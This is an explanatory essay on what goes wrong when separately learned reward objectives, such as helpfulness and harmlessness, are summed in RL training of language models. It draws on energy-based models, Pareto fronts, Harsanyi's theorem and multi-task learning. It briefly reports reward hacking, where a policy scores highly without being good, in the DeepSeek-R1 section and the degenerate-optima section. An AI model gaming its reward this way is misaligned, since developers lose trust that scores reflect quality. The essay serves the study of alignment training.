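# What goes wrong when separately learned value objectives are summed together

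## Rewards, energies and what adding them means

A large language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further to make its answers useful, safe and readable. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

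Developers usually want several qualities at once, since a response can be correct but unreadable, or helpful in a way that does harm. Each quality that training should raise is called an objective and has its own reward. Some rewards are simple rules, such as checking the final answer against the known one. Others come from a reward model, a second neural network trained on human or AI judgements to score one quality. In general, no single policy maximises every reward. The dominant practical workaround, according to *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026), is to multiply each reward by a fixed weight, add the results, and train on the total. This weighted-sum method is called linear scalarization.

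Three things can go wrong with the sum. In a degenerate optimum, the response or policy that maximises the sum fails the purpose of at least one of its terms, usually by going to an extreme. In mode collapse, the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few of the many acceptable responses. In neglect, one objective stalls or declines during training while the sum keeps rising. All three are easier to understand once we know which policy a sum of rewards favours. The exact answer comes from research on energy-based models, a family of models in which people have added learned functions together since the 1990s.

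### From comparisons to a reward

Relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, so developers show a labeller two responses to the same prompt and record which one the labeller prefers. The Bradley–Terry formula turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another is

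$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance of preference either way. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%.

The reward model is often a copy of the language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_l$ is the one the labeller rejected. This raises the probability that the model assigns to the labellers' choices.

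Only the difference between two scores appears in the formula. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt therefore leaves the predicted preferences for that prompt unchanged, and the amount added can vary from prompt to prompt. The comparisons determine only the gaps between scores for responses to the same prompt. A score of 7 has no meaning alone and can't be compared with a 7 on another prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy under the usual training objective. Offsets are therefore harmless in the ideal case, but the units of separately fitted rewards do affect their sum.

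### The training objective and its optimum

Maximising expected reward alone has an odd consequence. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the best policy under that objective puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response (or shares it among the winners, if there is a tie). This is so even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The usual objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

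$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are rare under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the responses.

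The optimum takes only a few lines to derive. Fix one prompt, leave $x$ out of the notation, and write both parts of the objective as a single sum over responses:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The last denominator looks like a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, repairs that. Call the result $\pi^*$. Then

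$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The policy has no influence on the first term. The second is at its best when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad r(y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(y).$$

The optimal policy gives each response its reference probability multiplied by the exponential of its total reward divided by $\beta$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. The odds between any two responses under the optimal policy equal their odds under the reference, times the exponential of their reward gap divided by $\beta$. Two responses with equal reward therefore keep their reference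 odds. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, use this property as their standard of comparison for other training methods.

Now put the weighted sum into the exponent. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \times e^{w_1 r_1(y)/\beta} \times e^{w_2 r_2(y)/\beta} \times \cdots$$

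Adding rewards multiplies distributions.

### Energies, products and mixtures

An energy-based model assigns every possible output a number, its energy, which is low for likely or desired outputs. The probability of an output is proportional to $\exp(-\text{energy})$. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 is usually impossible to compute, but comparing two outputs does not require it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026), a tutorial, describes a "residual" form, in which a learned energy corrects a base distribution that is already good. The optimal policy derived above has this form, with the reference policy as its base and the negative of the total reward, divided by $\beta$, as its energy. Adding rewards therefore means adding energies, so what researchers know about adding energies also applies to adding rewards.

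The classic case of adding energies is the product of experts. In *Products of Experts* (1999), Hinton proposed combining several models of the same data by multiplying their probabilities and renormalising:

$$p(y) = \frac{\prod_m f_m(y)}{\sum_{y'} \prod_m f_m(y')}.$$

Each expert $f_m$ can specialise in one constraint. An output that satisfies that constraint but violates another gets low probability, because a different expert contributes a small factor. Hinton's longer treatment, *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (2002), gives the example of sentences, where one expert could enforce agreement of tenses, another agreement in number between subject and verb, and a third the usual order of adjectives. It also notes that an expert can output any positive number, not only a probability. The exponential of a reward therefore qualifies.

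The more familiar way to combine models is a mixture, which averages their probabilities instead of multiplying them. To sample from a mixture, one picks a model at random and takes whatever it generates. To sample from a product, one has every model generate an output independently, and starts again until they all produce the same one. Hinton mentions this procedure as a way to understand the product, and adds that it is typically very inefficient. An output is fairly probable under a mixture if just one model gives it high probability, but under a product every model has to give it reasonably high probability. That is why people describe a mixture as roughly a logical OR and a product as roughly an AND. A product can also be sharper than any of its models, while a mixture can't be.

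*Compositional Generative Modeling* (Du and Kaelbling, 2024) gives planning as an example of the AND. One model assigns high probability to any sequence of moves that is possible in an environment, and a second assigns high probability to sequences that begin and end in the required places. Their product is high for sequences that meet both conditions.

In *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, Du, Li and Mordatch (2020) measured how well adding separately learned energy functions works on computer-rendered scenes. They trained one function on an object's position and another on its colour, generated images from each and from the sum, and used a classifier to check the results.

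| Energy used | Correct position | Correct colour |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 98.4% | 20.1% |
| Colour only | 12.8% | 99.7% |
| Position + colour | 80.1% | 81.3% |

The sum behaves like an AND, although each attribute scores about 18 points lower than with the energy trained for it alone. The OR combined two position energies with the soft minimum, the energy counterpart of a mixture. The object appeared in the first position in 43% of images and in the second in 41%.

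Hinton trained his experts together, so each could adjust to what the others already covered. His simulations suggested that experts that had first specialised separately were a worse starting point for this joint training than vague, random ones, because they got stuck in poor solutions more often. Today's separately trained reward models never have a joint stage, so each model's errors go into the product uncorrected.

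### Four responses and two rewards

Suppose a user asks how many tablets of a sleeping medicine to take, and only four responses are possible. The reference policy gives each response a probability of 25%, $\beta$ is 1, and both weights are 1. The scores are invented.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The usual dose, with a warning about alcohol | 2 | 2 | 4 |
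| B. Full dosing details, including how to exceed the limit | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C. A refusal to discuss medicines | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D. A dangerously wrong dose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under helpfulness alone, the exponentials of the four scores are 7.4, 20.1, 1 and 1, which total 29.5, so response B has a probability of 20.1/29.5, or 68%. Harmlessness alone gives the same result with B and C swapped, so C has 68%. For the sum of the two rewards, the exponentials are 54.6, 20.1, 20.1 and 1, which total 95.8. The mixture is the plain average of the two single-reward policies.

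| Response | Helpfulness alone | Harmlessness alone | Product (rewards added) | Mixture (half and half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 25% | 57% | 25% |
| B | 68% | 3% | 21% | 36% |
| C | 3% | 68% | 21% | 36% |
| D | 3% | 3% | 1% | 3% |

Neither reward alone ranks A first, but their sum does. A is presumably the answer the developers wanted. The mixture mostly gives either the dangerous answer or the refusal. Adding rewards works best in cases like this, where the product favors a compromise that scores well under both rewards.

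The AND is soft, though, because a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another. B and C each score zero on one of the rewards and still have 42% of the probability between them. If B's helpfulness score were 5 instead of 3, B would total 5 against A's 4 and take 66% of the probability, with its harmlessness still at zero. A low score rules out an option only if it is very low compared with everything else in the sum.

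If the weights add up to 1, the optimal policy for the weighted sum of rewards is the weighted product of the policies that are optimal for each reward separately. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) uses a version of this result to combine diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. Each model already serves one objective, and changing the weights requires no retraining. If both weights are 1, as in the example, one multiplies the two policies and divides once by the reference, which would otherwise be counted twice.

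### How DeepSeek-R1 adds its rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek has documented a pipeline of this kind in detail. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first describe a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which they trained with rules only:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{rule}} = \text{Reward}_{\text{acc}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{format}}.$$

The accuracy term checks a mathematical answer against the known result, or runs a program against test cases. The format term pays the model for placing its reasoning between designated tags. Both have the same weight. The resulting model reasoned well but mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, so for its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company defined another reward,

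$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}},$$

and added it directly to the total. The company's own comparison runs showed that this term slightly lowered the model's performance. DeepSeek kept it anyway, because people find the output more readable. It is a small, openly reported case of one objective paying for another.

A later stage of training brought in learned rewards as well:

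$$\text{Reward} = \text{Reward}_{\text{reasoning}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{general}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{language}},$$

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{general}} = \text{Reward}_{\text{reward model}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{format}}.$$

DeepSeek trained two reward models, one for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs and one for safety on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Each general query belonged to either the helpfulness data or the safety data and received only the matching reward. Unlike the four responses above, no response had a helpfulness score and a safety score added together. The two objectives interact across prompts here, because both train the same network parameters.

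The company was wary of learned rewards. It used none for reasoning tasks. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which a policy finds ways to score highly without being good.

### The optimum as an ideal

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes where training would end up with perfect optimisation, a network able to represent any distribution, and a fixed reference policy. Real training falls short of all this, and DeepSeek-R1 illustrates by how much. Its KL coefficient was 0.001. Read literally, that means a reward gap of just 0.01 multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. (The literal reading exaggerates or understates the true effect, since the training algorithm does not use raw rewards. It computes an advantage for each response, meaning how far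 its reward lies above or below the average for a group of responses to the same question, in standard deviations.)

DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. A penalty against a moving reference limits how fast the policy drifts, but not how far. Dai and Du show that if the reference is reset to the latest policy after each update, and each update reaches its optimum, the exponents add. With a fixed reward, $n$ rounds give the original reference times $\exp(n\,r/\beta)$, which concentrates increasingly on the highest-scoring responses.

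Other developers leave out the explicit penalty. Nicolicioiu and colleagues still consider the formula a reasonable model of such training, because training starts from the reference policy and rarely runs to convergence, so the policy tends to stay close to the reference. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions and two separate regions of equal reward, they found that DeepSeek's training algorithm kept both regions in use for any $\beta$ above zero, as the formula predicts. A language model is much harder to fit. Training on the KL-regularised objective amounts to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, and Dai and Du warn that fitting a distribution by this divergence tends to miss some of the target's peaks.

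Korbak and colleagues distinguish training that fails because the target distribution is wrong from training that fails because the policy does not approximate the target well enough. A degenerate optimum is a fault in the target, and better optimisation only brings the policy closer to that optimum. Mode collapse can occur because the target is narrow or because the policy covers only part of a broad target. Neglect of one objective can occur during training even when the target would serve both, so examining the optimum alone will not always reveal it.

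## Degenerate optima: what a weighted sum can and cannot select

In the sleeping-medicine example, adding two rewards ranked the sensible answer first, but whether that happens depends on the scores. Suppose a user asks for something risky but partly legitimate, and the policy can respond in only three ways. Two accurate reward models score the responses as follows.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
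|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 10 | 0 |
| Careful partial answer | 4 | 4 |
| Refusal | 0 | 10 |

Let helpfulness have weight $w$ and harmlessness weight $1-w$. Full compliance then totals $10w$, refusal totals $10(1-w)$, and the partial answer totals 4 for any $w$. Since $w$ or $1-w$ is at least one half, either full compliance or refusal always totals at least 5, so no weights make the partial answer win. Yet the partial answer is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other response beats it on one objective without losing on the other.

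Full compliance and refusal are degenerate optima here. To define the term exactly, let $\tau_i$ be the lowest acceptable score on objective $i$. A response $y^*$ is a degenerate optimum of the weighted sum if

$$y^* \in \arg\max_y \sum_i w_i\, r_i(y) \quad \text{and} \quad r_i(y^*) < \tau_i \ \text{ for at least one } i.$$

With a minimum of 3 on both objectives, only the partial answer is acceptable, and the sum can never select it. A policy is a degenerate optimum if it maximises the training objective but most of its responses fall below some minimum.

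Reward hacking can produce the same behaviour, but it does so because a faulty reward gives a bad response a high score, so a more accurate reward would remove the problem. In this case, the harmlessness model correctly gives full compliance a score of zero. More comparisons or a larger reward model would not help, because the problem comes from adding the scores together.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) traces this fault to the constant rate at which a sum trades one reward for another. A point gained on an objective that is already satisfactory counts as much as a point gained on one that is dangerously low. In the paper's example, two responses have the same total, although one is dangerously harmful and the other is acceptable on both objectives. The three-response example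 is worse than a tie, because equal weights rank the acceptable response last. The paper's remedy is to apply a nonlinear function to each reward before adding.

The KL penalty limits the damage without reversing it. Take weights of one half, $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives each response a third. The totals are 5, 4 and 5, so the optimal policy gives the partial answer

$$\frac{e^4}{e^5 + e^4 + e^5} = \frac{54.6}{351.4} \approx 15.5\%,$$

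and each extreme gets about 42%. Training has halved the share of the only acceptable response. At $\beta = 0.5$ the share falls to 6%, and at $\beta = 0.1$ to about 0.002%. With this reference policy, no combination of weights and $\beta$ can lift the partial answer above the third it started with, because the exponentials of the two extremes always average more than its own.

### Dents in the Pareto front

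We can plot each response as a point, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis. The Pareto-optimal points form the Pareto front. Points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. As this line slides outwards, the last point it touches has the highest total. The partial answer, at (4, 4), lies below the line joining the extremes at (10, 0) and (0, 10), so at any slope the sliding line passes it before reaching at least one of them. If the partial answer had scored (6, 6), it would lie above the line joining the extremes and win for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

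A front is convex if it bulges outwards everywhere, and a weighted sum can then select any point on it, given the right weights. A non-convex front has a dent, and no choice of weights selects the points inside it. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that if a front curves inwards along its whole length, weighted sums find only its two ends.

The dent also makes the weights hard to use as a control. Without a KL penalty, the best policy in the example always refuses at $w = 0.49$ and always complies at $w = 0.51$. A developer who finds the model too cautious and gradually raises the weight on helpfulness would see no change, then a complete reversal. The penalty softens the jump. Under the uniform reference, the odds of compliance against refusal become $e^{(20w-10)/\beta}$, so raising $w$ from 0.5 to 0.55 moves them from even to 2.7 to 1 if $\beta$ is 1, but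 to 22,000 to 1 if $\beta$ is 0.1.

Trying more weights doesn't help. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) reaches this conclusion for the design of structures, where engineers trade the amount of material against stiffness. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a much larger scale by training 100,000 very small networks to predict the torques of three robot arms, each with its own random weighting of the three prediction errors. The results bunched near the corners of the front, where a network does well on one or two arms and poorly on the rest. None fell in a large central region where performance is balanced, although two algorithms that adjust the weighting during training did reach it.

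Both works also suggest what causes the dents. Hu and colleagues prove that the achievable results of their networks form several curved surfaces, and in their illustration the balanced solution lies in a valley where the surfaces meet. In the structural designs, each family of similar designs has a convex front, but the combined front need not be convex. Language-model responses may well behave similarly. Variations on a compliant answer can trade a little helpfulness for a little safety, and so can variations on a refusal, but an answer halfway between the two may lose much of what made either good.

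### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The strongest theoretical reason to add objectives comes from welfare economics. In 1955, John Harsanyi asked how a group's preferences should depend on those of its members. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) restates his theorem with three premises. Here, the members are the objectives, and the outcomes they rank are responses.

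1. Each member's preferences follow a utility function, a scale on which a gamble is worth the average of its possible outcomes.
2. The group's preferences follow a utility function too.
3. If two gambles have the same expected utility for every member, they have the same expected utility for the group.

The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant. The reasoning is short. By the third premise, the group's expected utility depends only on the list of the members' expected utilities, so we can write it as a function $F$ of that list. Now toss a coin that gives the first gamble with probability $\lambda$ and the second otherwise. The group's expected utility for the combined gamble is the average of its two values, and the same goes for every member. Hence

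$$F(\lambda v + (1-\lambda)v') = \lambda F(v) + (1-\lambda)F(v'),$$

where $v$ and $v'$ are the two lists. A function that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant.

A weighted sum is sometimes the right objective. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mining company that extracts several minerals and sells them at market prices. The weights are the prices, and the sum is the company's income. In a variation, the company can send its equipment to a site with only the first mineral, a site with only the second, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even though no prices would make it the most profitable. An owner with that preference isn't maximising a weighted sum.

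Even before we consider the third premise, language-model training differs from the simple mine in two ways. First, learned rewards aren't utilities. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. In the example, the partial answer scores 4 points higher than a refusal on helpfulness, so labellers would prefer it in 98.2% of comparisons. Full compliance scores 10 points higher than a refusal, so they would prefer it in 99.995%. The sum therefore counts the partial answer as only 40% of the way from useless to fully helpful, although the two preference rates differ by less than two percentage points.

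A large gap in scores shows that labellers agree or that the choice was easy, not necessarily that much is at stake. Nearly everyone may prefer a well-formatted answer to a messy one and a correct dose to a lethal one, so the two gaps could be equally large. Labellers also don't usually choose between gambles, so their comparisons don't show whether a guaranteed score of 5 is as good as an even chance of 10 or 0. If the true utility were the square root of the score, each objective would still rank the responses in the same order, but the partial answer would have the highest total at equal weights.

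The other difficulty is choosing the weights. Harsanyi concludes that *some* weights exist, but the premises above don't fix their size or even rule out a negative one. Utilities also have no natural unit. Multiplying one objective's utility by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves the sum unchanged, so a weight of one half has no meaning until someone decides how a unit of helpfulness compares with a unit of harmlessness. The mining company can look up its prices, but a developer has to make a moral or commercial judgement.

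### Average rewards and single responses

A more practical defence of the sum relies on the fact that language models sample their responses at random. A coin flip between full compliance and refusal scores (5, 5) on average, which is better than the partial answer on both objectives. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states the general rule that picking one of any two policies at random, and following it throughout, gives the corresponding weighted average of their expected rewards. Allowing random policies therefore fills in the dents in the set of achievable scores.

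*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) makes this precise for problems with finitely many situations and actions. The average rewards achievable by policies that can choose actions at random form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. A policy is therefore Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises the weighted sum for some positive weights. Among policies that always take the same action in a given situation, some Pareto-optimal ones do not maximise the weighted sum for any weights.

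So the sum misses a Pareto-optimal *response* in the example, but no Pareto-optimal *policy*. Always giving the partial answer is no longer Pareto-optimal, because the coin flip beats it on both averages. The weights still give poor control over the policy. For any $w$ other than one half, the best policy is either to comply every time or to refuse every time. At exactly one half, every mixture of the two has the same total, so no weights single out the even mixture.

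The larger objection is that each user receives only one response. The coin flip averages (5, 5), but every response it produces scores zero on one objective. Half the users get a harmful response and the other half get a useless one. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of treatment plans that trade the chance of a cure against side effects. Each patient cares about their own outcome rather than the average across patients.

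This disagreement arises because one can average the rewards and then judge the averages, or judge each response and then average the judgements. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) notes that the two methods always agree if the judgement is a weighted sum, but can lead to different optimal policies if it isn't. If we judge by the lower of the two scores, for example, the partial answer gets a 4 either way, but the coin flip gets a 5 when we average first and a 0 when we judge first.

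Harsanyi's third premise fails for the same reason. A fourth response that scores (5, 5) every time would have the same expected scores as the coin flip, so if the scores are utilities, the premise requires a developer to be indifferent between the two. But a developer who wants each response to be acceptable will prefer the fourth.

Averages are still the right measure for some objectives. According to *It's a matter of timescale*, averaging first is natural for a policy used many times by someone who mainly cares about aggregate performance. The computing cost of long answers fits that description, because a long answer to one user and a short answer to another offset each other on the company's bill. The same isn't true of a dangerous answer to one user and a needless refusal to another.

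### The record of plain sums in multi-task learning

In practice, people have used weighted sums for decades, and they have often worked well in experiments. The best-known evidence comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks and training minimises a weighted sum of the errors. To stop the tasks from interfering with one another, researchers had by 2022 proposed many optimisers that change the weights or the individual training signals during training. Two papers from that year found that these optimisers added little.

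In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues trained models to translate English into French and Chinese. They varied the share of French in the training data from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect as varying the weights. Every special optimiser ended up on the trade-off curve that these fixed weights had traced. When they replaced Chinese with Romanian, which had far less training data, fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results on both languages, and no special optimiser matched them. Some of the gains in earlier papers disappeared once Xin and colleagues tuned the baselines properly.

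In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) added the errors with equal weights, without any tuning, and used standard techniques against overfitting. This matched the special optimisers on three image problems and on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks for reinforcement learning. With 50 robot tasks, a run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while runs with three of the special optimisers took more than a week.

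Later work has narrowed the finding. Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, chose harder combinations of tasks and compared each method with separate single-task networks. A negative number means the method did worse than the separate networks.

| Problem | Equal weights | Well-chosen fixed weights | Best special optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping digits, two tasks | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
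| Street scenes, three tasks | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| Molecules, eleven properties | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Equal weights did badly, but good fixed weights came close to the best special method every time. However, Gama and Grassi found those weights by first running a special optimiser and keeping the weights it settled on. Another set of weights obtained this way for the molecules gave results from about −50% to −95%. *AutoScale* (2025) reports more generally that weighted sums miss the non-convex parts of the front in theory but compete well in practice, and that finding good weights is a major open problem.

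How much of this carries over to value objectives depends on why weighted sums did well. Xin and colleagues cite a theorem that weighted sums can reach the whole front if every task's error is a convex function of the network's parameters. Hu and colleagues point out that neural networks don't meet that condition, so the theorem can't explain the good results. Their own partial explanation is that if a network is large enough to learn every task perfectly, the Pareto front shrinks to a single point, and any positive weights will find it. French and Chinese translation compete for room in the network, and a larger network reduces the competition. Xin and colleagues saw this when deeper models improved the whole trade-off curve.

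Compliance and refusal conflict within a single response, because a model of any capacity must either give the dangerous details or withhold them. Even the robot experiments don't test this kind of conflict. Each attempt earns the reward for only one task, so a low score on one objective never has to offset a high score on another within the same attempt. Results from multi-task learning are therefore good evidence that sums can handle limited capacity, but weak evidence that they can handle conflicting values. Lu and Jiang (2026) tested sums on language models directly in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, and likewise judge that the existing theories of linear scalarization don't transfer cleanly.

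### What a single reward can express

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) blame the single number rather than the addition. *Scalar reward is not enough* replies to a paper arguing that maximising one reward is sufficient for general intelligence. They grant that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but object that no weights favour the solutions in a dent, and that one number can't represent a strict order of priority, in which the second objective matters only between options that tie on the first. (This last claim needs finely graded scores. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, weights of 11 on the first objective and 1 on the second rank single responses in strict priority order.) They recommend keeping the rewards separate, partly so that people can see which trade-off a system made and change it later.

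Skalse and Abate prove a sharper result, which they present as a version of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning. Take any rule that ranks policies by their average scores on several rewards. If some single reward ranks all policies in the same order, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does so as well. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes four natural rules:

- putting the objectives in strict order of priority;
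- ranking policies by their worst average score;
- counting how many objectives reach a required level;
- maximising one objective once another has reached a required level.

The result concerns the ranking of *all* policies. Making one particular policy optimal is much easier, and Skalse and Abate show that every fixed policy that doesn't randomise is optimal under some reward. They ask for the full ranking because training rarely finds the true optimum, so the reward also has to order the imperfect policies correctly. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) also finds tasks that no single reward can express, and gives efficient algorithms for recognising them.

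Skalse and Abate prove a related limit for risk aversion. Someone might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this by passing the reward through a curve that flattens at high values, so that 11 is worth less than twice as much as 5.5. In reinforcement learning, the total reward is summed over many steps, and Skalse and Abate show that, in general, no step-by-step reward adds up to such a curved version of the total.

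Skalse and Abate mention an exception that is important for language models. If the possible courses of events form a tree, so that no situation can arise in two different ways, and no reward comes after a branch ends, then a designer can transform the total reward in any way. They set this case aside because it requires detailed knowledge of the environment. But when a language model writes a response, the tree is known, because each sequence of words produces a different text and no reward comes after the response is finished. A developer can therefore combine the helpfulness and harmlessness scores of each response by any formula before training. A reward of 1 for the careful partial answer and 0 for both extremes is an ordinary single reward, and the policy that maximises it gives the partial answer every time.

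When an agent collects rewards over many steps, a reward that depends only on the current step can't capture some goals. Suppose that at each step the agent can earn either one point of helpfulness or one point of harmlessness, and the designer wants the lower of the two running totals to be as high as possible. The right choice then depends on what the agent has earned so far, which such a reward can't take into account.

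## When adding learned energies gives the intended result

A weighted sum can miss the best compromise even when every reward is accurate. Learned functions also have errors, and researchers have most closely studied how those errors behave when the functions are added in work on diffusion models. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image step by step by following the gradient of the log probability, which is the direction of change that would make the noisy image more probable.

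Researchers call this gradient the score, although it is unrelated to the scores that reward models give. An energy is a negative log probability plus a constant, and the constant disappears in the gradient. People therefore add the gradients of two diffusion models when they want to add the two energies, which multiplies the two distributions.

### What the sum means

Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, asked when adding learned energies gives the intended result. Their main example uses simple computer-rendered scenes. One model generates images with a single object in the lower left corner, and another generates images with a single object in the upper right. The aim is an image with an object in each of those corners.

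Multiplying the two distributions, which the paper calls the simple product, can't produce an image with two objects. A product is zero wherever either factor is zero, and such an image has zero probability under both models.

A popular alternative starts from Bayes' rule. Let $c_1$ be the event that an image has an object in the lower left, $c_2$ the event that it has one in the upper right, and $p(x)$ the distribution of all training images. Once we know the image, we know whether each event holds, so the two events are independent given the image. It follows that

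$$p(x \mid c_1, c_2) \;\propto\; p(x)\,p(c_1 \mid x)\,p(c_2 \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{p(x \mid c_1)\,p(x \mid c_2)}{p(x)}.$$

This is the Bayes composition. It is correct if some training images contain both objects. If every training image has exactly one object, the left-hand side is undefined because the condition never occurs, and the numerator on the right is zero for every image with two objects.

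According to Bradley and colleagues, neither definition specifies which part of each model to keep. They propose choosing a function $\Pi_i$ for each distribution $p_i$ that extracts the features that matter, such as the pixels in one corner or the style of a painting. A distribution $\hat p$ is a projective composition if, for every $i$, the features $\Pi_i(x)$ have the same distribution whether $x$ comes from $\hat p$ or from $p_i$. There may be many such distributions, or none. For instance, if two models require different colours for the same object, no distribution can match both.

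The method they analyse adds a background distribution $p_b$ and counts each model only by its difference from that background:

$$\hat p(x) \;\propto\; p_b(x) \prod_i \frac{p_i(x)}{p_b(x)}.$$

The Bayes composition is the special case in which the background is the distribution of all training images. The formula provably gives a projective composition under a condition that the paper calls factorized conditionals. Divide the pixels into blocks that don't overlap, with one block $M_i$ for each model and a block $M_b$ for everything else. The condition has three parts:

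- Model $i$ fills block $M_i$ in its own way, independently of the other pixels.
- It fills all the other pixels exactly as the background does.
- Under the background, all the blocks are independent of one another.

Everything outside block $M_i$ then cancels in the ratio $p_i(x)/p_b(x)$, and the formula becomes

$$\hat p(x) = p_b(\text{pixels in } M_b) \times p_1(\text{pixels in } M_1) \times p_2(\text{pixels in } M_2) \times \cdots$$

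Each block now has the distribution that its own model gives it. Two objects can appear together although neither model ever generates two. (Without noise the ratios for such an image would be zero divided by zero, but the noise in a diffusion model gives every image some probability.)

A calculation in the paper's appendix shows that the background can determine whether combining models gives the intended result. In the calculation, an image is $n$ numbers, one for each location, where 1 means an object and 0 means none. Model $i$ generates a 1 at location $i$ and zeros elsewhere, plus a little Gaussian noise. If the background is all zeros, the most probable result of combining all $n$ models is a 1 at every location, as intended, but if the background is the average of the $n$ models, it is $1/n$ at every location.

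If an image has the same value $\alpha$ everywhere, all $n$ models give it the same probability. Their average does too, so every ratio equals 1 and only the background is left. Among these images, the background peaks at $\alpha = 1/n$. The simple product also peaks there, because a product of equally wide Gaussians peaks at the average of their centres. With nine locations, the image at this peak has a ninth of an object at each location.

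Bradley and colleagues then tried to place up to nine objects in rendered scenes.

| Models combined | Background | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One object at a fixed location | Empty scene | Works for several objects, then degrades |
| One object at a fixed location | One object at a random location | Fails, and often produces no objects |
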